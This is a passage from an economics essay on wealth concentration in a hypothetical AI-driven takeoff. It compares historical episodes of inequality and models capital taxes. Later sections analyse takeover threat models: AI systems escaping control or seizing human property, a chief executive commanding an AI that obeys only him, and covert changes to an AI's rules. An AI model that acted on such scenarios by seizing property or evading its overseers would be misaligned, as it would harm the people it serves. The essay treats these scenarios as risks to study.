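Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, doubts that owners gained much at workers' expense. Using newer data, Crafts agrees that output per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of wages, but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true if the prices of the things workers buy rise faster than the prices of the things they make. Suppose a weaver produces 40 percent more cloth and earns enough to buy 40 percent more cloth, while food and rent become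 25 percent more expensive relative to cloth. Wages remain the same fraction of the employer's revenue, but the weaver can afford only 12 percent more food and housing.

Prices moved in that direction for part of the period. Lindert (1998) reports in *Three Centuries of Inequality in Britain and America* that the price of food rose about 25 percent relative to other goods between 1760 and 1800, then fell back after 1815. He also reports that housing rents quadrupled relative to the cost of living between 1760 and 1835. If Crafts is right, the pause is better evidence of how scarce land and food affect living standards than of how machines affect the capital share.

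Lindert's best estimates give the richest 1 percent of households in England and Wales 43.6 percent of all wealth in 1740, 54.9 percent in 1810 and 61.1 percent in 1875. These rough figures come from *Unequal English Wealth since 1670* (Lindert 1986), which used thousands of probate records. Probate records list a dead person's goods but leave out most land, so Lindert added land and debts from other evidence. The outer bounds for the top 1 percent run from about 29 to 72 percent in 1740 and from about 30 to 65 percent in 1875, so the share may not have risen at all.

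Even at face value, the rise doesn't fit Engels' pause well. Almost two-thirds of it came before 1810, when land rents were rising quickly relative to wages. The top 1 percent also gained mainly at the expense of people just below them. Between 1740 and 1875, the next 4 percent's share of wealth fell from 30 to 13 percent, while the top 5 percent held about 74 percent in both years.

Land's shrinking share of household wealth hid some of the growing inequality. Land was the most unequally owned asset, and it fell from almost half of household wealth in the late seventeenth century to 18 percent in the 1870s. The top 1 percent's share of wealth excluding real estate roughly doubled, from 19 percent in 1740 to 38 percent in 1875. Lindert calculates that if real estate had been as small a part of wealth in 1740 as it was in 1875, the share held by the top 5 percent of adults would have risen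 by 6 percentage points instead of falling by 3.

A takeoff would probably shift the mix of assets in the opposite direction, towards company stock, so the fairly stable share of wealth held by Britain's richest people gives little reason to expect similar stability in a takeoff.

### The United States, 1774 to 1913

The American colonies were far more equal than Britain. The richest 1 percent of households owned 16.5 percent of wealth in 1774, according to Alice Hanson Jones's study of 919 estates, which Lindert cites. This figure treats enslaved people both as having no wealth and as the property of others. Among free households alone, the top share was 14.3 percent. By the First World War, the top 1 percent's share had reached about 40 percent, according to a comparison of countries in *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy*, by Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal.

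Total output grew by roughly 4 percent a year between 1820 and 1913. More than half of that was population growth, so output per person rose by only about 1.5 percent a year.

The most famous fortunes of the period came from railways, oil and steel. Railways joined local markets into a national one, which a single company could then dominate. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil bought out most of its rivals and was refining about 90 percent of the country's oil by around 1880. Andrew Carnegie, who had arrived from Scotland as a poor child, sold his steel company in 1901 for $480 million. The federal government had no permanent income tax until 1913 and no lasting estate tax until 1916.

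These founders are the closest historical match for the founders of AI companies, and their fortunes were a similar share of the country's wealth. Historians usually put Rockefeller's fortune at about $900 million in 1913, or roughly half a percent of national wealth. Musk's was 0.7 percent of household wealth when SpaceX listed.

It is less clear how much of the rise in the top share these companies caused. Lindert finds that wealth became more concentrated in most decades after 1774, including those before the Civil War, when few of the great industrial fortunes existed. Concentration dipped in the 1810s, 1820s and 1860s, and during the First World War. The 1860s dip is unsurprising, since emancipation freed nearly four million people whom slaveholders had counted as part of their wealth. Lindert and Williamson conclude in *Unequal Gains* that American inequality has followed particular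 historical forces, such as demographic change, rather than a fundamental law of capitalism.

### Paris and France, 1807 to 1914

French records are unusually good because the state taxed estates of every size from 1791. Until the First World War the rates were below 2 percent, so heirs had little reason to hide wealth. Piketty and colleagues collected the records of everyone who died in Paris in ten different years between 1807 and 1902, and linked them to later official tables.

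The top 1 percent of Parisians left 51.2 percent of all wealth in 1807 and 53.0 percent in 1867, so little changed in 60 years. By 1913 their share was 72.1 percent. In France as a whole, the share rose from 43.4 percent in 1807 to 48.0 percent in 1867 and 54.9 percent in 1913. The national figures before 1902 are less certain, because Piketty and colleagues had to infer them mostly from the Paris records.

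The increase came from large industrial and financial fortunes. The stock market boomed in the 1850s, and over the following decades the richest Parisians held less of their wealth in buildings and more in shares and bonds. Aristocrats had become more prominent among the very rich until the 1840s, but that trend then reversed. In these respects the period resembles the first stage of a takeoff, when a new kind of asset makes its owners rich and old fortunes fall behind.

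But by 1913 the people at the top were mostly not entrepreneurs. Early in the nineteenth century, the richest Parisians at death were in their fifties. In 1902, those who died in their eighties left four times as much on average as those who died in their fifties, and 73 percent of the Parisians who died that year left nothing. Piketty and colleagues conclude that extreme concentration went together with a class of retired people living off their capital. This pattern may be more relevant to a world without wages than Carnegie and Rockefeller are. France also reached a higher top wealth share than the United States, even though its output per person grew more slowly, at about 1 percent a year.

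### Why concentration fell after 1914

In France, the top 1 percent's share of wealth fell from 54.9 percent in 1913 to 29.9 percent in 1947 and 21.3 percent in 1994. Cummins, who analysed every English death and probate record from 1892 to 1992, finds that the top 1 percent's share there fell from 73 to 20 percent over that century. These years included Western Europe's fastest period of sustained growth, with French output growing by about 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973.

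Piketty (2007) argues that the fall in French income inequality in the first half of the twentieth century was "mostly accidental", whereas the economist Simon Kuznets had held that inequality falls by itself in a mature economy as workers move into better-paid industries. Wages in France were about as unequal at the end of the period as at the start, but the rich lost much of their capital income. War, inflation and the Depression destroyed large fortunes, and progressive taxes then kept the owners from rebuilding them. The top French tax rate on estates left to children rose from 5 percent in 1902 to 35 percent by the mid-1930s. The historian Walter Scheidel similarly argues that, over thousands of years, large reductions in inequality have nearly always needed mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or deadly epidemics.

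In *Wealth and History* (2021), Waldenström attributes most of the rise in wealth equality to ordinary people's savings. Across six Western countries, housing and funded pensions grew on average from about a quarter of private wealth in 1950 to about three-quarters today. In the Human Progress interview *The Rise of Wealth Equality in the West*, he says that home ownership rose from 20 or 30 percent of the population to 60 or 70 percent. His strongest evidence against the view that the world wars made wealth more equal is that the same change happened in Sweden, which stayed out of both.

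The two explanations can both be true. Suppose the richest 1 percent own 60 units of wealth and everyone else owns 40. If war and taxes halve the top fortunes, the top share falls from 60 to 43 percent. If everyone else's wealth triples and the top fortunes stay the same, it falls to 33 percent. If both happen, it falls to 20 percent, which is about the share that France and England ended up with.

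Saving by ordinary people could in principle have caused all of this, but only if the top fortunes stopped growing for 60 years while everyone else's wealth grew sixfold. Sixfold growth is plausible, since it takes only about 3 percent a year. It is much less plausible that the top fortunes stopped growing during an economic boom unless something held them back, most obviously high taxes.

In France, the timing favours Piketty's explanation, because about three-quarters of the fall between 1913 and 1994 had happened by 1947, before pensions and home ownership had spread very far. Waldenström accepts that France and Germany may be exceptions to the claim that the wars had no lasting effect on wealth relative to income. Sweden is better evidence for Waldenström, but it does not isolate the effect of saving, because it also taxed large fortunes and high incomes heavily.

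Cummins's records raise a different problem for Waldenström because they suggest that ownership did not spread very widely. The proportion of English people who died with any significant wealth rose from 10 percent in the 1890s to 40 percent by 1950 and then stopped rising. The median person died with almost nothing throughout the century, and after 1950 wealth shifted only among the richest 30 percent. These records miss some of what people owned earlier in life, since pensions often end at death and many people spend their savings in old age. Even so, a fall in the share held by the richest does not mean that the poorer half gained much.

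### Land reform in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea combined much faster growth with fairly low income inequality, and both had redistributed farmland first. South Korea's 1950 reform limited most holdings to about three hectares. Taiwan capped rents in 1949, sold public land to farmers, and in 1953 made landlords give up most of the land they rented out, paying them partly in shares of state companies. Both economies later grew by 8 or 9 percent a year for about three decades. Taiwan's Gini coefficient for household income was only about 0.3 in 1970.

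There are no reliable estimates of top wealth shares for those decades, so the evidence that wealth was widely spread is indirect. Land reform left no class of large landlords to collect the gains from growth, and it made it easier for many farming families to keep their children in school. Manufacturers then hired so many people that wages rose quickly.

Equal ownership of land did not lead to equal ownership of industry. In South Korea, the government steered cheap credit to a few family-controlled conglomerates, such as Samsung and Hyundai, which came to dominate the economy. Using inheritance tax records, the economist Kim Nak Nyeon estimated that the top 1 percent held about a quarter of the country's wealth by the early 2010s. So spreading wealth broadly before a takeoff would limit inequality most if that wealth included the assets about to grow in value. Giving every household shares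 in AI companies would do much more than giving it a farm or a house.

### State assets in China and Russia

China after 1978 is the closest a very large economy has come to a takeoff. Its official growth rate was close to 10 percent a year for three decades. When reform began, the state owned most of the country's wealth. It gave farming households the right to use land, divided fairly equally within each village, and in the 1990s it sold city flats cheaply to the people living in them. It kept control of the largest banks and industrial companies, while entrepreneurs built new private ones. Thomas Piketty, Li Yang and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the top 1 percent's share of household wealth rose from about 15 percent in 1995 to 30 percent in 2015.

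Russia gave away its companies much faster, and its economy was shrinking at the time. From 1992, every citizen could get a voucher to exchange for shares. Inflation had wiped out people's savings, and many who needed cash sold their vouchers straight away to managers and outside investors for very little. In 1995 and 1996, the government borrowed from a few large banks and pledged its stakes in oil and metal companies as security. It did not repay the loans, and a handful of businessmen got some of the country's most valuable companies for a fraction of their worth. Filip Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman put the top 1 percent's share of wealth at 22 percent in 1995 and 43 percent in 2015.

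The top share roughly doubled in both countries over the same 20 years, although output per person grew about three times as fast in China. Russia's wealth became more concentrated than China's, and the way each state privatized its assets explains this better than growth does. China's figure also leaves out the companies that the state kept. No household owns those stakes, so their growth did not add to the measured wealth of the top 1 percent or of ordinary households.

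Russia's vouchers also show that starting with an equal share of every company does little for people who have to sell it within weeks to buy food. A takeoff that ended wages could put many households in that position.

### How quickly the richest pulled ahead

These episodes started from very different top shares, which makes the changes hard to compare. A more useful number is how much faster the wealth of the top 1 percent grew each year than the wealth of everyone else. If the top share goes from s₀ to s₁ in T years, this yearly lead is

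**lead = [ (s₁ / (1 − s₁)) ÷ (s₀ / (1 − s₀)) ]^(1/T) − 1**

In the takeoff estimate for the United States, the top 1 percent's wealth grows by 27 percent a year and everyone else's by 21 percent. Dividing 1.27 by 1.21 gives 1.05, so the ratio of the top 1 percent's wealth to everyone else's rises by about 5 percent a year. The table compares this rate with past periods of fast growth. Growth rates are approximate, and the wealth shares mix figures for households, adults and people who had died, so small differences between the rows mean little.

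| Episode | Yearly growth of output per person | Top 1 percent's share | Yearly lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1740–1875 | Rising from 0.3% to 1% | 43.6% to 61.1% | 0.5% |
| United States, 1774–1913 | 1–1.5% | 16.5% to about 40% | 0.9% |
| France, 1807–1913 | 1% | 43.4% to 54.9% | 0.4% |
| Paris only, 1867–1913 | 1–1.5% (France) | 53.0% to 72.1% | 1.8% |
| France, 1913–1947 | 0.5% | 54.9% to 29.9% | −3.0% |
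| France, 1947–1994 | 3% | 29.9% to 21.3% | −1.0% |
| China, 1995–2015 | 9% | 15% to 30% | 4.5% |
| Russia, 1995–2015 | 3% | 22% to 43% | 5.0% |
| Takeoff estimate, ten years after share prices triple | Far above any of these | 40% to 52% | 5.0% |

The lead does not consistently rise with growth. France had a negative lead both when it was barely growing and when it was growing quickly, and Russia's lead was slightly larger than China's despite much slower growth. *Wealth Inequality in the long run* (Alfani and Schifano, 2021), which extends wealth data for several countries back to 1820, likewise finds that wealth inequality is only weakly correlated with output per person, and that the correlation is not always positive.

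These differences depended less on growth than on what people owned at the start, how much employers needed workers, and what governments taxed or gave away. The relative importance of these three factors is hard to judge from so few cases, especially because the factors affected one another. Korean land reform, for example, was a government policy that changed who owned land before the boom.

By this measure, the takeoff estimate looks high. In the nineteenth century, the richest pulled ahead by at most 1.8 percent a year. Rates of about 5 percent appear only in China and Russia, where the state was handing over or selling a large part of the country's wealth. Paris before 1914 is closer to the milder version of the estimate, in which a gap of two percentage points in growth rates lets the richest pull ahead by 1.7 percent a year.

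However, the estimate looks ordinary when measured per doubling of the economy instead of per year. American output doubled about seven times between 1774 and 1913, and the ratio of the top 1 percent's wealth to everyone else's rose about 19 percent with each doubling. In the takeoff estimate, total wealth doubles about three times in ten years, and the ratio rises about 17 percent with each doubling.

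Which comparison is better depends on why the richest pull ahead. If they reinvest more of their returns, their lead should grow as returns rise, and a takeoff could produce a century of divergence in a decade. The lead should not grow with returns if it comes from events that take a fixed amount of time, such as raising children and passing on an estate. Returns near 30 percent would make reinvestment more important, so a lead well above the nineteenth-century range seems likely to me. But the full 5 percent has no precedent in a country where private owners already held most of the wealth.

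### How much equality depended on work

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that production in past periods always needed people. Machines displaced many workers, but growing economies still needed labour, and wages eventually rose in every country discussed here. Much of what made wealth more equal depended on this demand for labour.

The connection is clearest for homes and pensions. Most people bought their house with a mortgage, which banks grant mainly because they expect the borrower to keep earning. A workplace pension is pay that the worker receives later. In the Britain Allen studied, workers earned too little to save, so owners supplied nearly all the new capital and kept it. That changed in the twentieth century, partly because wages had become high enough for workers to save.

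Fast growth also used to favour the young. Piketty and colleagues point out that when incomes rise quickly, younger people earn more at every age than their parents did, so they can accumulate wealth faster. They suggest this is one reason old people no longer dominated the top of the French wealth distribution after 1945. Without wages, growth would favour existing asset owners, who are mostly older.

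Reasonable estimates of how much of the twentieth-century fall in concentration came from wages range widely, from perhaps a quarter to well over half. In the example with fortunes of 60 and 40, saving by ordinary people accounts for 23 to 27 of the 40 points by which the top share falls, depending on whether the saving or the losses at the top come first. Wages seem to have played a smaller role in France, where only about a quarter of the fall came after 1947, when most of the growth in homes and pensions took place, and taxes probably caused some of that quarter. Wages may have mattered more in Sweden, which had no wartime destruction.

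The rest came from losses at the top, which do not directly depend on anyone having a job. But governments may have been willing to impose those losses partly because they needed ordinary people. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that countries taxed the rich most heavily after conscripting millions of men, because voters thought it unfair for the poor to risk their lives while the rich made money from the war. A government that fought with machines would face less of that pressure.

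Inflation might also erode large fortunes less than it did after 1914. Piketty and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that before the war, rich, elderly Parisians held a disproportionate amount of their wealth in low-yield assets such as government bonds, which pay a fixed sum however much prices rise. Most of the wealth at the top today is in companies, which can raise their own prices as other prices rise.

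## Deciding whether ownership claims would keep their value

Every estimate so far assumes that people who own shares before a takeoff can collect profits on them afterwards. A share is only an entry in a register, and it has value because courts, police and managers act on it. In a takeoff, machines might replace the people who enforce these claims.

A claim can survive a great upheaval in law and still lose most of its value, or it can fail outright. In 2015 the British government paid off perpetual bonds that partly refinanced debts from the South Sea crash of 1720. They had outlasted the industrial revolution and two world wars, but prices had risen about a hundredfold since 1914, so the holders got back very little in real terms. Russian bondholders did worse, because the Bolsheviks repudiated the tsarist debt in 1918.

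### Why money might buy more than it does now

Rudolf Laine argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that money would become more powerful once AI replaces human work. Rich people today often struggle to buy results, because the most talented people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise and often unwilling to work just for money. If an AI system were as good as the best researcher, anyone who could pay for the chips could run a copy. Laine's main example is that SpaceX beat the better-funded Blue Origin through talent. A reader replied that SpaceX never had less money than Blue Origin, but the general argument doesn't depend on this case.

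Laine also expects countries and companies to compete for investors during the takeoff, which would leave little political interest in equalizing wealth. But Laine also argues that governments would need their citizens less once machines did the work and the fighting. By the same reasoning, they would also have little need for passive shareholders. Investors have leverage while they can withhold money or take it to a rival country. Once a country has machines that can build more machines, its government could seize them and reinvest the output itself. Laine's argument about competition for investors is therefore strongest early in a takeoff.

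### Doubts about human control

Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything while people still control it and today's property law still applies. He thinks AI escaping human control is more realistic, and that if abundance did arrive, ideas about property would change considerably. (He also expects people to keep creating work for one another, which would support wages but would not make shares any safer.)

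In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists the assumptions behind Trammell's scenario. People must survive, own most of the capital and make sensible investment decisions in a world of much smarter machines. Others must also respect their property indefinitely, however much they own. Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows if these assumptions hold, but thinks such a world makes little sense.

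Thompson and Mowshowitz give reasons to think AI is less likely to bring about an economy driven by capital. Trammell set out to explore what follows if it does, and they do not find a mistake in that reasoning. The length of the forecast also matters. If ownership claims had a 2 percent chance of failing each year, 82 percent would survive ten years but only 13 percent would survive a century. This objection therefore applies much less to the ten-year projection for the example economy than to a forecast about who will own galaxies.

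### Dilution

Companies often issue new shares to pay for growth, and existing shareholders lose money from this only if the new shares sell for less than they are worth. Suppose a company worth 1,000 has 100 shares and sells 50 more at 10 each. Someone with 10 shares now owns 6.7 percent of the company instead of 10 percent, but their shares are still worth 100. If the company instead sells the new shares for 4 each, perhaps to insiders, every share is worth 8 and the existing shareholder has lost a fifth of their shares' value.

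They can also fall behind when the growth happens in new companies, which index funds buy late. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 S&P Dow Jones Indices rejected proposals to shorten its 12-month wait for newly listed companies and to waive its profitability rules. Funds that track its indexes therefore miss at least the first year of trading.

Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, compares people in a takeoff to landed aristocrats in the industrial revolution. Aristocrats owned most capital and controlled politics, but factories and railways created new fortunes, and landowners lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Millidge expects AI systems to displace human owners in the same way, because the AIs would understand the new industries better. Even if existing owners lost only 1 percent of new value to newcomers at each stage, their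 share of the economy would keep shrinking.

How quickly this happens depends on how much the newcomers capture. Suppose they take a fixed fraction ℓ of the growth on existing owners' assets, while total wealth multiplies by M. Then

**fraction of wealth left to existing owners = M^(−ℓ)**

| Newcomers capture | Wealth grows 8.5-fold | 1,000-fold | Million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of growth | 98% | 93% | 87% |
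| 10% of growth | 81% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% of growth | 34% | 3% | 0.1% |

The first column matches the ten-year projection, in which total wealth rises from 1,200 to about 10,200. A leak of 1 percent would hardly matter on that scale, because the economy would have to double a hundred times before existing owners lost half their share. Millidge's conclusion therefore depends on a different guess, that existing owners keep less than half of new value. He offers no data for this guess, and the newcomers in his historical examples were human industrialists. Human newcomers change which people are rich, but the total that people own would fall only if AI systems owned property themselves.

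Current law does not let AI systems own anything. Mowshowitz thinks this rule would make it hard for AIs to do business, but that dropping it would let them end up with all the capital, since they would be the best investors. One reader of Millidge's essay answered that if AI systems reliably worked for their owners, people would have equally capable investors on their side and could keep most of their share. This answer seems right, but it depends on solving the control problem first.

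Owners can also lose control of a company while they still hold all their shares. Millidge points out that managers already know far more about a company than its investors do, and that AI managers would widen this gap. *Keeping capital is the challenge* warns that investments will keep their value only if investors can still get reliable information.

Dilution does not have to make anyone poorer. If newcomers captured half the growth in the example, the 100 households would own 34 percent of all wealth after ten years, but would have 2.9 times their starting wealth. Readers who disputed Millidge's comparison noted that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average.

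### Seizure

Governments could take large fortunes directly. Scott Alexander, replying to Laine on the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2025, considers government intervention "pretty likely". He argues that voters tolerate great wealth partly because they think the economy needs entrepreneurs, and that they might be less tolerant of rich people who no longer work and live forever. Mowshowitz also expects heavy taxes or confiscation if democracy survives. Laine considers such intervention unlikely, but is mostly thinking of the scramble during the takeoff itself, whereas the voters Alexander describes could act before or after it. How a government would then use the money is a separate choice, and *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) classifies the main proposals.

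AI systems might also seize property. The strongest argument that they would not comes from Guive Assadi, who works at an AI company. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that taking everything from human owners would make all property less secure, including the AIs' own. He defends this in an interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), using the example of Alaska, where all property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, but everyone else would then wonder whether their property would be taken next.

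Alaska's property equals about half a percent of US household wealth. Suppose investors require a 7 percent return and expect 2 percent growth. By the earlier formula for share prices, a new yearly risk of just 1 in 4,000 that they will lose everything would lower prices by half a percent, enough to cancel the other states' gain.

The same calculation gives the opposite answer when the victims own most of the wealth. If AIs own 10 percent of all property and seize the other 90 percent, they end up five times richer even if the seizure halves the value of everything. If they own 99 percent, seizing the last 1 percent gains them almost nothing, and a small fall in property values from lost confidence would outweigh it. On this argument, people would be most at risk early on and safer once dilution had made their share small.

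Filan doubts that AIs would worry about losing their own property next, because they could draw a line between owners who do useful work and owners who do none. Assadi replies that every AI system expects newer ones to make it obsolete eventually, so none would want a rule that useless owners lose their property. Filan notes that this reply works only if AI keeps improving after people have stopped being useful. Assadi also cites Soviet Russia, where industrial output fell 80 percent after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories. But Russia was also in a civil war, and the people who lost their property included many whose work the economy needed, so the fall in output is weak evidence about the effect of taking property from owners who do nothing.

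Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose trade as the basis for peace between people and AIs instead. They argue that under present law, each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does. If AIs could own property and make contracts, many small deals would give both sides something to lose from conflict. According to Assadi, their proposal assumes that AIs would still want to hire people, which they might not under full automation.

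### Rule by whoever commands the machines

Property might also stop mattering without anyone confiscating it. Lermen (2026), in *On owning galaxies*, argues that property has always rested on force. If a chief executive had an extremely powerful AI that obeyed only him, he would not step down just because the board had a legal right to remove him. Lermen adds that even an AI that cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

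Alexander replied in a comment on Lermen's essay that AI systems may keep following their developers' published rules, which require them to obey the law and might also require them to defer to a board or a government. A chief executive who wanted to change those rules in secret would need his safety staff's help and would have to hide the change from shareholders and officials. Alexander compares this to a hospital director trying to get the staff to poison patients he dislikes. Another reader replied that a whole company might turn its AI against outsiders more easily than one person could turn it against the company.

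I find Alexander's argument fairly convincing about a lone usurper but less convincing about a coalition. He accepts that a small group could take charge and suggests its members might keep money because they are rich. Even then, money would not put someone in charge. In the same exchange he quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, in which the richest tycoons rank below the few people who control the AIs.

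Ordinary people might have even less protection. Trammell hopes they could keep some influence through their capacity to do damage. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on Trammell's essay, objects that biological weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines. Such a state would treat a population with that capacity as a danger to reduce.

### Whether relative wealth would matter amid plenty

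Some of these writers think distribution would hardly matter if everyone had enough. Thompson asks why anyone should care about owning robots if robots already meet every material need. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) that some of the elite have promised to give money away, and jokes that the worst outcome under a rich elite would therefore be owning a moon in someone else's galaxy.

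This is reasonable for food, clothes, medicine and anything else machines can make more of, provided people without wages get some income. Relying on gifts could be slow. Laine calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift came to $500,000 for everyone on Earth. At 30 percent growth a year, this would take about 42 years.

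But growth cannot increase the supply of some things, such as seaside land. If everyone spends the same fraction of their income on seaside land, each household's share of it equals its share of total income. In the earlier case where output grows tenfold and wages double, the bottom half can buy 2.6 times as much of anything whose price has not changed, but its share of the seaside land falls from 31 to 8 percent. Alexander expects land on Earth and authentic old artefacts to rise enormously in price because their supply is fixed.

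Status is also limited, since not everyone can be near the top. Thompson thinks that happiness depends on how people compare with others, and that social media has made people feel worse off by showing them the lives of richer people. Mowshowitz cites a recent review in *Nature* that found that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. If so, envy is a weak reason to worry about the distribution of wealth.

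Political influence is a stronger reason to worry about inequality. If two rival donors both spend ten times as much on an election, neither gains an advantage over the other, but anyone who cannot keep up loses influence. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise relaxed about inequality, accepts this concern. Unequal wealth could also make property less secure, because people with enough influence can rewrite the rules about who owns what.

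### Putting the cases into the estimate

A forecast should give each of these cases a probability and report the wealth distribution for each separately. The probabilities below are illustrative. The first row is the ten-year projection for the example economy. The figures for the bottom half assume that these households never have to sell assets to cover living expenses. In the dilution case, AI systems capture half the growth on households' assets. In the seizure case, the government takes 90 percent of the richest household's wealth at the end of the ten years and keeps it.

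| Case | Weight | Households' part of all wealth | Richest household's share of household wealth | Bottom half's share of household wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims hold | 40% | 100% | 54% | 1.4% |
| Dilution by AI owners | 20% | 34% | 54% | 1.4% |
| Government seizure | 15% | 52% | 10% | 2.7% |
| One household commands the machines | 15% | 100% | Nearly 100% | Almost nothing |
| AI systems take control | 10% | None that is secure | No figure | No figure |

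Dilution leaves the richest household's share of household wealth at 54 percent, because every household loses the same proportion to the AIs. But that household holds only 18 percent of all wealth, which a forecast that reported only inequality among people would not show. In the fourth case, a different household may become the richest.

The last case has no wealth distribution, so the average excludes it. Across the other cases, the weighted average of the richest household's share happens to be 54 percent, the same as if claims were perfectly secure. Yet there is a 15 percent chance that the government has taken most of the largest fortune, a 15 percent chance that one household controls nearly everything, and a 10 percent chance that nobody's shares are worth anything.

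## Adding taxes, transfers and shared ownership

A government can narrow the gap in what people spend without changing who owns anything. To see what would change ownership, take the example economy just after share prices have tripled, when the richest household has 500 of the total wealth of 1,200. As before, its wealth grows by 27 percent a year and everyone else's by 21 percent. Now suppose that at the end of each year the government takes a fraction t of every household's wealth and returns it in equal payments to all 100 households, who save it. If the richest household starts the year with a share s of all wealth, it ends the year with

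**next share = (1 − t) × 1.27s / (1.27s + 1.21(1 − s)) + t/100**

The first term is what the levy leaves of its own fortune, and the second is its equal payment.

| Yearly levy | Richest household's share after 10 years | After 50 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 89% | 100% |
| 1% | 49% | 70% | 79% |
| 2% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| 5% | 34% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 21% | 3% | 2% |

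A levy of about 2.8 percent would hold the share at its starting level of 41.7 percent.

With a 2 percent levy, the richest household's wealth grows by about 24.5 percent a year. Total wealth grows by 21 percent when that household owns almost nothing and by 27 percent when it owns almost everything. The household's wealth and total wealth grow at the same rate when it owns about 58 percent, so its share settles there. A levy of 4.7 percent (1 − 1.21/1.27) would slow the household's growth to 21 percent, the rate at which everyone else's wealth grew before the levy. With a higher levy, only its equal payment keeps its share from shrinking towards zero. This 4.7 percent threshold would fall to 1.6 percent if the richest household's wealth grew by 23 percent before the levy instead of 27, because the gap in growth rates would be smaller.

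The share changes slowly because the levy mostly offsets the growth gap. Even with a 5 percent levy, the richest household would own 13 percent of all wealth after a century.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone saves the payments. In the first year, a 5 percent levy would raise 74, or 0.74 per household, which is more than the old wage of 0.6. Households without wages would spend much of that. If every household spent its whole payment, the poor would live far better, but the levy would shrink all fortunes by the same fraction, and the richest household would own 54 percent after ten years, the same as with no levy.

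Assuming fixed growth rates also leaves out how people respond to taxes. Rich households might save less, move or hide their assets, and lower saving could slow the whole economy. But a tax rate that sounds severe now might be light in a takeoff. A 2 percent wealth tax takes two-fifths of a 5 percent return but a fifteenth of a 30 percent return.

### The case for taxing capital, and who would pay

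Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep wealth inequality from becoming extreme. A flat consumption tax with its revenue paid out equally would not discourage saving, but they think it would still let ownership of capital become completely concentrated. To prevent that, a person's future tax bill has to rise faster than their wealth. They also think full automation would remove one traditional objection to redistribution, because the economy would no longer need to reward people for hard work.

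A tax that reduces saving would permanently slow growth if machines could build more machines without people, because growth would then depend directly on saving. Today, a fall in saving makes an economy somewhat poorer but does not permanently lower its growth rate, which depends on better technology. In an automated economy with a 30 percent return on capital, saving 75 percent of income would produce growth of 22.5 percent a year. If a tax lowered saving to 65 percent, growth would fall to 19.5 percent, and after 30 years the economy would be less than half as large as it would have been without the tax. It would still be about 200 times its original size, so people could reasonably accept slower growth in exchange for a more equal distribution.

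Albrecht objects that workers might end up paying the tax. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, a tax leads them to build less capital until the pre-tax return rises enough to compensate them. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall.

This effect is large in the earlier case, where savers require a 4 percent return and the elasticity of substitution is 2. Without a tax, capital grows to nine times its starting level and wages reach 108. With a 20 percent tax on capital income, savers need 5 percent before tax, so capital stops at 2.9 times its starting level and wages reach only 77. The tax raises 18. Even if workers received all of it, they would have 95, less than the 108 they would earn without the tax. Owners' after-tax income would fall much further, from 216 to 71, so the tax would make incomes more equal but both groups poorer.

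Trammell and Patel's call for international coordination does not answer this objection. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving capital to another country, but as Albrecht points out, they could still consume their wealth instead of investing it.

But the objection is much weaker in a takeoff. If machines return 30 percent, a 20 percent tax on that return leaves 24 percent, and savers who require 4 percent still have a strong reason to build more. Under full automation, there are also few wages left to fall. Albrecht is mainly concerned with the decades before then, when people still depend on their pay, and his warning about a heavy capital tax seems right for that period.

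### Why capital could leave more easily

Investors can build new factories in another country, even though they rarely move existing ones. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one country raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that, at a 5 percent return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after around a decade. At a 30 percent return, this would take about a year and a half. It would happen even sooner if equipment wore out or became obsolete quickly.

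Automation would also give investors more places to move their capital. A factory that needs no skilled workers could operate in an almost empty country, and eventually in international waters or in space, where no government collects tax. Today other countries can threaten a tax haven because its economy is small. The United States, for example, got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to banks that did not report American customers. If capital alone drove growth, a haven that attracted enough of it might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope AI could help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, but they admit this hope is tenuous.

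These arguments apply mainly to taxes collected where machines are located. A wealth tax based on where owners live would also cover their factories abroad, so they could avoid it only by moving themselves or concealing what they own. As Trammell and Patel note, people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. A residence-based tax therefore looks more practical for a single country, if it can find and value foreign assets. But it would raise no revenue from the country's foreign-owned machines.

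### What governments could still tax

Most tax revenue now comes from wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise as capital's share of income increases:

**maximum revenue / output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))**

Here α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when their after-tax pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when the capital share is 40 percent, but less than 10 percent when it is 90 percent.

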